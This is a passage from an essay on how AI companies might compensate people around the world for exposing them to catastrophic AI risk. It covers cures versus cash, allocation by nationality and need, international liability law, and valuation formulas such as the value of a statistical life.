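The OpenAI Foundation wants to use some of its money to cure diseases. Medicine seems more suitable as compensation than computing power, because it can restore some of the chance of survival that people lose to AI risk. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to a woman's chance of dying over the next twenty years, and new treatments the Foundation pays for reduce it by two. She can then expect to live longer than she would have without AI. Jones's result about AI and mortality rests on similar reasoning.

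But a cure helps only people who have the disease or might get it. A better malaria vaccine could save the life of the farmer's child in Malawi but would do almost nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan, which has eliminated malaria. A treatment for dementia would be worth more to the girl, since she might need it in seventy years, but would come too late for many old people who bear the risk today. Research on many common diseases would reach more people, though still very unequally.

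People must also be able to get the treatment. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* suggests that AI could provide new medicines for poor countries, but that how much these countries gain from new technology will depend heavily on their skills, institutions and infrastructure. If a hospital in California offers a new cancer therapy for $400,000, the farmer gains nothing from it. She could benefit if the Foundation also paid for doses, clinics and nurses in Malawi.

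A donor who wants to relieve suffering is right to help the sick first. Someone compensating people for exposing them to risk has less reason to do so, because a healthy woman and her sick neighbour face the same chance of extinction. If only the neighbour gets a cure, it may do a lot of good, but the healthy woman still hasn't received what she is owed.

### Reducing the risk and paying for it

Safety work can help everyone exposed to the risk, even if they never apply for anything or own a phone. If researchers find a way to make AI systems reliably obey people, the girl, the farmer and the wealthy Norwegian all become safer, as do people not yet born.

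Reducing a risk doesn't pay for the risk that remains, though. Suppose AI companies impose a 1% risk of death on the girl, and safety work then cuts this to 0.6%. They owe her less than before, but they have not paid her for the remaining 0.6%. Similarly, a factory owner who fits a filter to his chimney owes his neighbours less for the smoke, but he can't also deduct the price of the filter from what he owes them for the smoke that still gets through.

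Credit is harder to assign when a company protects people from other companies' systems. Suppose OpenAI adds half a percentage point to the girl's risk of death, and its Foundation pays for defences that cut her risk from rival developers' systems by the same amount. She would then be as safe as if OpenAI had never existed. This is probably the best case for treating safety work as payment, because the work restores the safety that OpenAI took from her.

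But nobody could check the numbers, because estimates of the total risk vary so widely that a claim to have removed half a percentage point would be little better than a guess. OpenAI would also have an interest in guessing high, and it would have to subtract from its figure any risk it created by pushing its rivals to move faster.

Safety work also protects the people who pay for it. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. This is useful to China, but the United States would have good reason to do it even if it owed China nothing. A developer likewise has good reasons to pay for safety work, since he wants to stay alive and to sell a product that customers trust. If the work makes him confident enough to build a much more powerful system, the total risk may not fall.

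A company that spends generously on safety can still owe people something for the danger it has not removed. That does not make safety work a bad use of money. Many people exposed to the danger might prefer a safer world to a payment, and it would be perverse for a company to cut its safety budget to fund payments.

### Cash and the recipient's choice

Someone who owes a debt usually can't choose what to pay it with, as they could choose a gift. If a builder owes his neighbour $500 for damage to her car, he can't insist on giving her $500 worth of piano lessons instead. Similarly, donors are free to fund cures or safety as a gift, but they have much less freedom to choose if they want the money to count as compensation.

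Cash lets the recipient choose what to buy. An AI company might offer the farmer a year's chatbot subscription with a list price of $240. With $240 in cash, she could buy the subscription, but she would more likely spend the money on fertiliser or school fees. The subscription would also cost the company less than $240 to provide, so the company could appear to pay her more than it gave up.

People can't individually buy a vaccine that nobody has invented, or a lower chance of human extinction. Suppose a fund could either give $1 to each of the world's eight billion people or spend $8 billion on safety work that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. The safety work would reduce each person's chance of dying by one in 10,000 and prevent 800,000 expected deaths. Most people would probably think this was worth more than a dollar. Yet if they received the dollar, few would donate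 it to safety work, because one dollar makes no noticeable difference and each person benefits from everyone else's donations anyway.

This is a good reason to spend some of the money collectively, but not a reason to let the donor decide how. A company's directors may overrate safety research that helps them sell their products, or diseases that affect people they know. Representatives of the exposed people could decide how much to spend on safety before the fund paid out the rest in cash. They would have to come from many more countries than the United States and China, and someone would have to represent children like the girl in Azerbaijan.

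## Allocation by nationality

Musk's promise covers children in America, and Sanders's bill would pay Americans. Both leave out more than 95% of the people exposed to the risk. A country may have good reasons to look after its own citizens first, so leaving others out is not necessarily wrong.

### The case for paying home citizens first

Someone who wants the United States to pay Americans first could argue as follows:

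1. A state owes more to its own members than to foreigners.
2. American taxpayers and institutions supported the AI industry, so they deserve a return.
3. Only the United States can tax American AI companies effectively.
4. American voters will not support payments to people abroad.

The state's duty to its members and the taxpayers' support are reasons to think that Americans have a better claim to the money than other people. The limits of taxation and of voters' generosity restrict only what a government can do, so someone could accept both limits and still think that the companies owe a farmer in Malawi as much as they owe an American.

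Nearly everyone accepts some version of the duty to members. The American government pays for schools in Ohio but not in Malawi, and few people think this unjust. Its citizens pay its taxes, obey its laws and may have to fight in its wars, so it owes them things it does not owe to foreigners. But this duty governs only money the state is free to spend. If an American military aircraft accidentally destroyed a warehouse in Mexico, the government could not refuse to pay for it on the grounds that schools in Ohio needed new roofs. Companies such as Anthropic have no citizens, so they do not have this duty. An American company that poisons a Canadian river cannot defend itself by saying that it cares more about Americans.

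The taxpayers' support is a better reason, because it would also apply to the companies' money. American defence and science agencies funded AI research long before it was profitable, but other countries helped. Canada funded Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when few people expected much from it, and the most advanced chips come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. This reason also favours taxpayers rather than citizens, because a Malawian nurse who works in California has supported the industry more than an American who grew up in Paris and has never paid American tax.

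Treating American taxpayers as investors in AI also implies, awkwardly, that a farmer in Malawi should probably be paid before them, if she has a claim at all. A business normally pays what it owes to outsiders before it pays a return to its investors. Investors also have less right to complain about the danger. If a town council invests in a fireworks factory, the townspeople can reasonably ask for some of the profits, but they have less right to complain about the danger than people across the river who had nothing to do with the factory, because the townspeople helped create it.

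For the most part, only the home state can tax the companies. Other governments can tax what a foreign company earns from their residents, as France did in 2019 with a 3% tax on certain digital revenues, but only the United States could realistically take half of OpenAI's stock. Even the home state has limited power. Basu, writing in Mint, proposes giving ordinary people everywhere a share of the global economy's profits, but warns that a country that tried this alone could suffer ruinous capital flight. He thinks it would take an international agreement, and cites world trade rules and labour conventions as precedents. But a state's power to collect the money does not determine who should receive it.

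The claim about voters is also plausible, but their unwillingness to pay does not cancel a debt, and private donors can honour their pledges without voters' approval. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year. Its chief executive thinks philanthropy is well suited to causes that a majority would not vote for, such as global health.

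Feasibility matters a great deal to anyone designing a fund. Paying only Americans would be better than paying nobody, since Americans are also exposed to the risk, but it would leave most of the debt unpaid.

### Claims that do not depend on a passport

Suppose a chemical plant stands beside a river that marks a border, and a leak would be equally likely to kill a farmer on either bank. The two farmers differ only in nationality, so if the owner owes the farmer on the plant's side something for this danger, it is hard to see why he would owe the other farmer nothing.

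Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if the United States shared the gains from AI only with its own citizens, nearly everyone would bear the risk without being paid. Even if China also paid its citizens, almost four fifths of humanity would receive nothing.

Many philosophers reject global egalitarianism, the view that justice requires reducing inequality between people in different countries as well as between fellow citizens. But some of its best-known opponents still accept duties that would cover the far farmer, so this argument can appeal to them too.

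Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe each other a fair distribution of wealth only if they live under the same state. The state forces them to obey its laws and claims to act in their name, so it has to justify to them the inequalities those laws produce. No world government does this, so Nagel thinks Americans and Malawians do not owe each other a fair distribution of wealth. But he thinks everyone has basic rights against violence, enslavement and coercion, and a duty to rescue people in immediate danger, whether or not they share a state.

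A defender of national preference could reply that a small risk of an accident is neither violence nor coercion, but this would not support a fund for one country. It is a fair point, and Nagel does not settle whether a pure risk infringes anybody's rights. But if a pure risk creates no claim to compensation, it creates none for Americans either, so the reply is an argument against compensation in general.

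In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller defends special obligations to fellow nationals. He thinks nations that make different choices may fairly end up with different levels of wealth, but he also holds nations responsible for the burdens they place on outsiders. A nation may keep the gains from investing wisely, for example, but it is also responsible for the harm if it pollutes its neighbour's water. On this view, the United States could have a good claim to most of the wealth from AI, provided it also took responsibility for the risk.

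In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge bases his account of world poverty on the duty not to harm outsiders. He relies on this duty because almost everyone accepts it, while libertarians and many others deny that people must help strangers. Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep people in poverty. For example, the rules let whoever seizes power in a poor country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which encourages coups and leaves the citizens with the debts. He concludes that rich countries owe the poor compensation rather than charity.

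Critics reply that poor countries might be even poorer under different rules, so it is unclear whether the existing ones harm them. The case against AI companies is simpler in that it concerns a few companies rather than the entire world order. But poverty already kills people every day, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen.

Another argument for national preference starts from personal attachment. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism*, an opinion piece criticising effective altruism and the donors it influences, defends the ordinary feeling that a daughter matters more to her parent than a stranger half a world away. That feeling is a good reason for a father to buy his daughter a bicycle before he buys one for a stranger's child, but it doesn't excuse him from replacing the other child's bicycle if he backs his car over it.

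If a fund is too small to pay everyone in full, a further question is whether the home country's citizens should at least be paid first. A similar problem arises when companies become insolvent. American bankruptcy law generally gives foreign creditors the same rights as domestic ones, so a supplier in Toronto does not have to wait until every supplier in Detroit has been paid. If AI companies owe people compensation, there is little reason to treat those debts differently.

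### The knowledge of humanity and the people of one country

Sanders defends public ownership of AI partly by arguing that the technology is built on humanity's knowledge. This premise supports payments to people in every country, but he told AP that the benefits "will be shared by the American people".

He could try to close the gap with three arguments, but none fully succeeds. He could argue that Congress has power only over American companies, but that limits only whom it can tax, and it could send the proceeds anywhere. He could argue that every country should tax its own AI companies for its own people. That would work for China, but Malawi has no frontier AI company to tax, although its people have contributed to human knowledge too. Or he could argue that Americans contributed more than their share, which is probably true but doesn't fully support his conclusion. English makes up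 a little under half of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and plenty of that English comes from Britain, India, Nigeria and elsewhere.

If the fund's annual payout of 5%, or about $350 billion, were divided among all 8.3 billion people alive instead of only Americans, each person would receive about $42 rather than more than $1,000. The farmer in Malawi would certainly notice $42 a year, though an American might hardly notice it.

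Sanders's bill would also give Americans more control over the risk. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block corporate decisions that hurt Americans. This would protect foreigners too if the danger were extinction. But if a company had to test an agent in a way that endangered either American or Australian websites, the commission would have a clear mandate to prefer endangering the Australian ones.

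Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, had the opposite worry about Anthropic. In October 2026 he complained that its Public Benefit Fund would be "USAID 2.0", a reference to the American government's foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. The comparison implies that the money would go abroad, which may turn out to be right. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) report in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* that the company did not say whether the fund's shares would go directly to Americans.

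But USAID spent public money, and Americans who wanted it spent at home were entitled to object. The fund consists of shares in a private company. Taxpayers might bear some of the cost through tax deductions, but not most of it. The comparison also assumes that a payment abroad must be aid. If Anthropic owes the girl in Azerbaijan money for exposing her to danger, paying her is no more foreign aid than paying a Taiwanese factory for chips. Luckey could still deny that Anthropic owes her anything, but he would have to base his argument on risk rather than nationality.

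### Consent by governments

Governments routinely accept risks on behalf of their people. They license nuclear power stations, approve new medicines and set speed limits, and citizens who disagree usually have to put up with the result. If Congress voted to allow frontier AI after an honest debate about the danger, an American on the losing side would have less to complain about than someone whose country had no debate.

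Even so, a government's right to impose a burden does not remove the need to compensate the people who bear it. The American government can take a family's house without their consent to build a road, but the Constitution requires it to pay them. Likewise, a vote to allow frontier AI could make the risk legitimate, and the companies could still owe compensation to the people who bear it.

American voters cannot accept the risk of catastrophic AI on Azerbaijan's behalf. Azerbaijan's government could in principle accept it for an Azerbaijani girl, but nobody has asked it to. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories acknowledged this danger but did not agree to bear it, and neither Malawi nor Azerbaijan was among them.

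If a government could not change anything by objecting, its silence is poor evidence of consent, even if it lets people use chatbots and has not demanded a halt to AI development. If Malawi banned every chatbot, a farmer there would face the same risk of extinction. If Vashistha is right about how little say the rest of the world has, most governments have had no real opportunity to consent.

Some governments may have done more than stay silent. The Norwegian state has knowingly taken a share of the profits from AI through its sovereign wealth fund's Nvidia shares, which resembles accepting a risk in return for payment. It may be fair to deduct these profits from whatever the companies owe Norwegians, as with the teacher whose pension fund owns AI shares. But a government that buys shares in a chip designer has not thereby negotiated over its citizens' survival.

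A poor country's government might accept a bad deal even if somebody negotiated with it. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. In 1986, as part of the agreement that made the islands self-governing, their government accepted a $150 million fund as settlement of all past, present and future claims from the tests. A special tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but the fund had far too little money to pay them, and American courts refused to hear their claims.

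The islanders' government was bargaining with the power that ruled it, and it signed away claims before anyone knew how large they were. Defenders of the settlement can say that this government was elected and that a small country is free to decide that independence is worth more than further compensation. An AI company might similarly persuade an indebted government to waive its people's claims in return for a data centre and some free software. Such a waiver might well be legally valid, but it would be much harder to believe that the farmer had agreed to it.

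Requiring every state to agree would not help. Nearly 200 governments would each have a veto, and some would use it to extract concessions on fishing rights or debt. This would lead to the same stalemate as requiring individual consent. Compensation avoids the stalemate, but only if the money reaches the people who did not consent.

### International law on harm across borders

International law on cross-border damage goes back to a dispute over a metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from the smelter drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the earlier damage, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear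 and convincing evidence of the injury. It also ordered controls on the smelter to prevent further damage.

The far farmer from the river example would have a strong claim under this ruling once the plant had leaked, but the girl in Azerbaijan would not. Nobody can point to an injury in her case, and estimates of the risk vary too widely to be clear and convincing evidence of one.

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers who draft rules for the United Nations, went further in 2001. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which seems to describe frontier AI. A state that hosts such an activity should require permission for it, assess the risk, and notify and consult other states that the activity could affect. In an emergency the host state should warn them without delay, whereas OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell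 Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would cover a radioactive leak but probably not the theft of files from a Medicare website. An AI-designed pathogen is a harder case because its effects are physical, but a terrorist, rather than the developer, may release it.

Under the Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. States should make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without requiring victims to prove fault, and should require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. Foreign victims should have access to remedies at least as prompt, adequate and effective as those for victims of the same incident in the state where the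 activity takes place.

The principles conflict with paying citizens first, at least after a disaster. If an American AI system caused an accident that killed people in Texas and in Malawi, the United States would go against the principles by compensating only the Texans. However, the principles do not bind any state, and they concern damage rather than pure risk. They support the girl's view that her nationality should not matter much more strongly than they support her view that someone should pay her in advance.

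It is also unclear how these ideas would work for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that harm from AI will increasingly cross borders while liability law stays national. In one hypothetical case, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a victim can probably sue the local company, but whether Meta is also liable is unsettled. A court may also have to decide which country's law applies, and victims in countries with weak courts and small insurance markets may have no way to get compensation.

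Tran looks to nuclear power for a model. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty mostly among European countries, the operator of a reactor is liable without proof of fault. Its insurance pays at least the first €700 million, its home state at least the next €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million more. These layers add up to €1.5 billion, which would cover less than 2% of a $100 billion AI disaster.

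The nuclear treaties can also exclude people based on their country's membership rather than their nationality. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna Conventions operated separately and had different members. Tran explains that an accident in a country that belonged to one treaty did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. Some countries, such as China, still belong to neither. A liability treaty for AI that the United States and China refused to join would not cover most of the companies that matter, and Tran expects rivalry between the two countries to make agreement difficult.

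Tran is also wary of letting governments guarantee the payments. Public money can be a reasonable way to support vaccination, which benefits everyone, but if governments covered the losses from AI while shareholders kept the profits, taxpayers would be subsidising the risk. She does not recommend a particular scheme but thinks any workable one will probably combine strict liability, shared funds and cooperation between states.

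### Paying states or persons

An international fund could give money to governments or directly to individuals. The UN Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage gives it to governments, for harm from climate change. Poor countries had demanded "climate reparations" from the largest historical polluters, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* reports that these did not materialise. Instead, rich countries make voluntary pledges to the fund, and developing countries can request grants from it.

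Governments apply for funds on behalf of their people. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that Pakistan has requested $20 million for a three-year recovery project that the UN Development Programme would carry out. A Pakistani whose house has washed away cannot apply directly, and a Norwegian is excluded because her country is rich.

The fund's first call for proposals drew 176 requests from 119 countries, worth about $2.8 billion, according to FRLD (2026), the fund's own account of its July board meeting. The board raised the money available in this start-up phase from $250 million to $342 million, about 12% of what countries requested. At least half is for small island states and the countries that the United Nations classifies as least developed, which include Malawi but not Azerbaijan.

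By mid-November 2026, four years after countries agreed to create it, the loss and damage fund had not paid out anything. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that only the projects in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti were ready for approval in July. The board put off its decisions until December so that it could compare more proposals. Rich countries have pledged $822 million, but by July the fund had received less than $500 million of it.

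The board made its first funding decision on 22 October, setting aside $20 million for Nepal, where floods in August had killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The sum is less than 0.5% of the government's estimate of the cost of rebuilding, and Nepal must still submit a proposal for final approval. The fund's Dominican co-chair, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, told AFP that it is not an emergency fund and can act only with the money it has. That is a fair defence of the board. The fund is short of money mainly because donors decide how much to give, as they would in a voluntary fund for AI risk.

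Paying governments rather than individuals has advantages. A government can build a flood barrier or a disease laboratory, which no individual could buy with a small payment. It may also have the only usable list of the country's residents. Making 119 transfers is also much cheaper than making several billion.

But countries have very different populations, and the loss and damage fund caps each request at $20 million for all of them. A $20 million grant divided equally among a country's people would be about 67 cents per person in Nepal and less than ten cents per person in Nigeria. A flat cap makes some sense for a fund that pays for projects. In a fund that compensated people for exposure to AI risk, it would treat a Nigerian's life as worth less than a Nepali's because Nigeria has more people. Any payment to governments would therefore have to be proportional to population.

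The money may also never reach the people who have the claims, which is a worse problem. International law has traditionally treated an injury to a citizen as an injury to her state, so Canada paid the American government, not the farmers, for the damage from the Trail smelter's fumes. The International Law Commission recommends that a state pass such money on to the injured person, but the recommendation is not binding. A corrupt government could keep a farmer's share, and the AI company could still show that it had paid. If the company owes compensation to a particular person, paying her government should not by itself settle the debt.

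Direct payment is possible in some poor countries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme offered compensation to people seriously injured by vaccines supplied through Covax, the scheme that sent doses to poorer countries. Tran notes that claimants did not have to prove fault and that the programme covered conflict zones and places with weak governments. But it only had to deal with people who had fallen ill and made a claim, while an AI fund would owe something to healthy people who had never heard of it.

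A fund could also send the money through governments without letting them keep it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council set up a commission that paid out about $52 billion in compensation, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue. Governments collected their citizens' claims, passed on the payments and had to report what they had distributed. Migrant workers from countries such as Bangladesh and Sri Lanka received fixed sums of a few thousand dollars for having to flee. UN agencies filed claims for Palestinians and others who had no government to do it for them.

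## Allocation by need, and how much each person would be owed

Whether a fund pays people directly or through their governments, somebody has to decide how large each payment should be. Suppose the farmer in Malawi and the wealthy woman in Norway both bear a 1% risk of death from AI. A company that wanted to compensate them would have to put a price on that risk and decide whether the farmer's poverty should raise her payment, lower it or leave it unchanged.

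### The price of a small risk

Economists price such risks with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each insist on an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident every year. Together they receive $10 million a year for one extra expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Because this figure adds up payments for small risks, it doesn't mean that any worker has agreed to die for $10 million.

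American agencies use figures like this to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and Jones takes $10 million as the standard value for an average American. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the American economy produces per person in a year, which is roughly $85,000. Jones explains that the amount can exceed a year's output because the risk threatens all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more.

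Jones estimates how much to spend on making AI safer, not what anyone is owed. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction and that spending could remove at most half of it. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for a decade. The same $10 million price on a life can be used to set compensation, but it may be too low for people who never agreed to the risk. Workers in dangerous jobs chose them, and the people who fear death most presumably work elsewhere. Nobody can avoid AI by changing jobs, so a fair price would have to satisfy those more fearful people too. In surveys, people also tend to demand much more money to accept a danger than they would pay to escape it, partly because their savings limit how much they can pay but not how much they can demand.

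### A payment that comes only if AI turns out well

Under the proposal by Bostrom and his co-authors, people receive their share only if things go well. The payment has to be slightly larger because a recipient might die before she can collect it.

Let p be the probability that AI kills her, L the value of her loss in money, and B the payment she receives if she survives. She loses L with probability p and receives B with probability 1 − p. The two balance when

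(1 − p)B = pL, so that B = pL/(1 − p).

With a 1% risk and a loss of $10 million, B is $100,000 divided by 0.99, or about $101,000. The extra $1,000 makes up for the 1% chance that she will never be paid. At a 10% risk, the payment rises to about $1.11 million, compared with $1 million if she received the money in advance. At 0.01%, it is about $1,000 either way. The amount therefore depends far more on the estimate of the risk than on whether payment is conditional.

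The formula works only for small risks. It assumes that each additional percentage point of risk costs the same, but someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might refuse the $10 million that the formula gives for a 50% chance. At Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%, the formula gives about $10 billion, which probably no sane person would accept.

The formula also assumes that money can compensate for a risk of death, which may be true only up to a point. Suppose the best life that money could buy would be twice as good for her as the life she has now. She would then never accept a risk above 50%, however much the company offered, because a less than even chance of something twice as good is worth less than what she has. If the best life would be only a tenth better, the highest risk she could reasonably accept is about 9%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner,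 2025) finds something similar for humanity as a whole. It models a planner who decides on everyone's behalf whether to develop AI that can do all human work. Unless the planner can eliminate the risk of extinction, the planner would often prefer not to develop such AI. This changes only if extra consumption can make a life better without limit. So if the risk is anywhere near 10%, there may be no payment large enough to justify accepting it.

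The calculation also gives no weight to people other than the recipient, and Jones describes his baseline as entirely selfish. A mother who dies in a car crash can hope that her children will live, but in an extinction they would die with her, and most parents would demand far more to accept that. A fund could pay extra for this, but it might then pay twice for the same death, since each child already has a claim for their own life.

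A more mundane problem is that the world would be richer by the time the payment arrived. If AI had doubled the recipient's income by then, an extra dollar would probably mean less to her than it does today, so she would need more of them.

### Adjusting the price for income

The $10 million figure is from the United States, and most countries have no reliable figure of their own. For these countries, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) recommend starting from an American value, based on what workers earn for dangerous jobs, and adjusting it for the difference in income between the United States and the country in question.

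The size of the adjustment depends on the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, the value is proportional to income. Suppose the Norwegian has an income of $80,000, close to the American average, and the farmer has $1,000. The farmer's value is then $10 million multiplied by (1,000/80,000) raised to the power of the elasticity. The Norwegian's claim for a 1% risk is $100,000 throughout, but the farmer's varies enormously:

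| Income elasticity | Value placed on the farmer's life | Her claim for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | About $1.1 million | About $11,200 |
| 1 | $125,000 | $1,250 |
| 1.5 | About $14,000 | About $140 |

*The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that American agencies typically assume an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6 when they adjust for income growth over time. Between countries, this range gives odd results. It can imply that a farmer with $1,000 a year would pay $11,200 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which the farmer could never do. Comparisons between countries and research on long-term growth both support elasticities above 1.

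But Hammitt and Robinson warn that using a high elasticity can put the value of a person's life below their future earnings, which contradicts economic theory. At an elasticity of 1.5, the farmer's life is valued at about 14 years of her income, or $14,000. If she is 25 and works for another 40 years, she will earn about $40,000. Hammitt and Robinson advise analysts to treat future income or consumption as a minimum. Applying that minimum would raise her claim from $140 to about $400, but her life would still be valued at 1/250 of the Norwegian's.

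Economists have a good reason to make such adjustments. Suppose Malawi's government could prevent one death by spending $1 million on crash barriers. If it used the American value, it would build them, and Malawians would have $1 million less for clinics and fertiliser, which they might want much more. Using a lower value respects how people would choose to spend their own money. It can also save more lives, if the clinics prevent more deaths than the barriers.

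This reasoning holds only when the same people pay for the safety and benefit from it, but with compensation, one party imposes the risk and another bears it. A company that owed the Norwegian $100,000 and the farmer $140 could cut its bill by moving the danger from Norway to Malawi. It can't do that with the risk of extinction, but it could choose which country's hospitals or power stations to expose to an untested system, and at the adjusted prices, endangering the poor would always cost less.

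In the mid-1990s, some climate economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, used prices of this kind, valuing deaths in rich countries at about fifteen times deaths in the poorest ones. Developing countries protested, and the summary that governments approved in 1995 conceded that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

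Someone could defend the adjustment by appealing to Nozick's idea of full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than before. If the farmer would willingly accept a 1% risk for $1,250, that sum fully compensates her by her own standards, and a payment of $100,000 would make her far better off than if AI had never existed. This is a serious argument, but her low price may show only how badly she needs money. A man with hungry children might sell a kidney for $500, but a surgeon who took it while he slept and left him $500 could hardly claim to have paid a fair price.

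Market compensation, the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, would probably be higher. If the farmer could refuse permission and knew the company was paying Norwegians $100,000 each, she would have no reason to settle for $1,250. The adjusted value is therefore better understood as the minimum a company could owe her than as the proper amount.

### One price for every life, or payments of equal worth

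The simplest alternative is to pay everyone the same for the same risk. The American radiation law already does this within each group it covers, since a downwinder receives $100,000 whether she was a banker or a cleaner.

The fund that Congress created for victims of the September 11 attacks took the opposite approach. It had to consider how much each victim would have earned, and its payments for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7 million. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it, later argued that such funds should pay the same amount for every death. One argument for the unequal payments is that a family that loses a high earner loses more income. That argument is much weaker for a payment to someone who bears a risk and survives, since she has lost no wages.

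A fund that uses a single price must also decide how high to set it. If everyone alive had a claim to $100,000 for a 1% risk, the total would be about $830 trillion, or seven years of world output. The average person in the world earns much less than the average American, so the fund could instead use a worldwide value. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* includes a global figure as well as separate ones for high-, middle- and low-income countries. Adjusting the $10 million in proportion to income gives a world average of about $1.8 million, or about $18,000 for each 1% claim. The farmer would then receive 18 years' income. The Norwegian would receive less than three months' income for a risk she values at $100,000, and could fairly complain that this did not cover her loss.

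Even at the lower price, the companies would owe about $150 trillion, far more than they could pay. Economists usually take a bill this large to mean that an activity costs more than it is worth, unless it also brings very large benefits to people who do not pay for them. If the risk is 0.01% rather than 1%, the bill falls to $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's total value at its listing price.

A fund could also try to make each payment worth the same to its recipient. It would then pay poor people less, because an extra dollar is worth more to them. If the worth of a dollar falls in proportion to income, $80 means as much to the Norwegian as $1 does to the farmer. To benefit them equally, the fund would have to pay the Norwegian $100,000 and the farmer $1,250. Economists get the same sums by adjusting the value of life in proportion to income. Jones's model assumes that the worth of a dollar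 falls even faster, with the square of income, so $80 for the Norwegian would match little more than one cent for the farmer.

Supporters of equal worth can reply that both women lose the same chance of life and should get back the same amount of well-being, but that rule would pay the Norwegian 80 times as much because she was already rich. Equal dollars for equal risk seems a better rule. It makes endangering a poor person cost as much as endangering a rich one, though it will overpay the farmer by her own valuation or underpay the Norwegian by hers.

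### How need bears on payment

The farmer's poverty could increase her payment in three different ways. It may expose her to more danger, as poverty probably did for many people during Covid-19. It makes each dollar more useful to her. And it may give her a claim on richer people even if nobody has endangered her.

People who are more exposed to a risk are owed more compensation in the strict sense. If an engineered pandemic carried a 2% risk of death for the farmer and a 1% risk for the Norwegian, a company that put the same price on every life would owe the farmer twice as much. Her poverty matters here only because it makes her more likely to die. A man poorer than the farmer might have a smaller claim than the Norwegian if he lived on a remote island that the disease would probably never reach.

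How useful a dollar is to each person does not change what the company owes, but it can help decide whom to pay first when a fund is too small to pay everyone in full. Suppose both women bear a 1% risk and the fund owes each of them $100,000 but has only $10,000. An equal split would give each woman $5,000, which is five years' income for the farmer and about three weeks' income for the Norwegian. The money would do much more good if the farmer received all of it.

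Creditors sometimes accept a rule like this. When an American company goes bankrupt, its employees can collect their unpaid wages, up to a limit, before most suppliers get anything, partly because workers can least afford the loss. The suppliers' claims are still valid. Likewise, the fund could pay the farmer first and still owe the Norwegian $100,000.

The Norwegian might object that her claim would be a formality, because billions of people are poorer than she is and she would never be paid. One compromise would be to give everyone a small equal payment first and divide the rest by need.

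A claim based on poverty alone is a matter of distributive justice. If the farmer should have more because she is poor, Norway's oil fund has as much reason to help her as an AI company does. Charities backed by AI company founders may help her because of her poverty, and she may well prefer their money to a smaller sum labelled as compensation.

If the Norwegian's risk rose to 10% and the farmer's stayed at 1%, a company that compensated people for risk would owe the Norwegian about ten times as much as the farmer, but a donor who cared only about poverty would still give everything to the farmer. Anyone designing a fund to recognise both exposure and need has to decide how much weight to give each.

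### The Seabed Authority's formulas

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor outside every country's jurisdiction, has been working on a rule of this kind. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the minerals there "the common heritage of mankind". Mining companies would pay royalties to the Authority, which would have to share the money fairly among its member states.

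The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) gives two reasons for sharing. One is that humanity owns the minerals jointly, which entitles everyone to a share regardless of need. The other is redistribution, under which poorer countries should get more. The convention supports both, since it declares the seabed a common heritage and requires particular consideration for developing countries. Neither reason is compensation for risk, but an AI fund that counted both exposure and need would also have to combine an equal claim with an unequal one.

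The Authority tested three formulas that combine population with income per head. The original one multiplies a country's share of the population by the average income of all member states divided by the country's own income. The version that did best in the Authority's tests takes the square root of this product. If P is a country's share of the population, G its income per head and M the average income per head of all members, the country's share of the money is

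S = √(P × M/G) ÷ the sum of √(P × M/G) for all member states.

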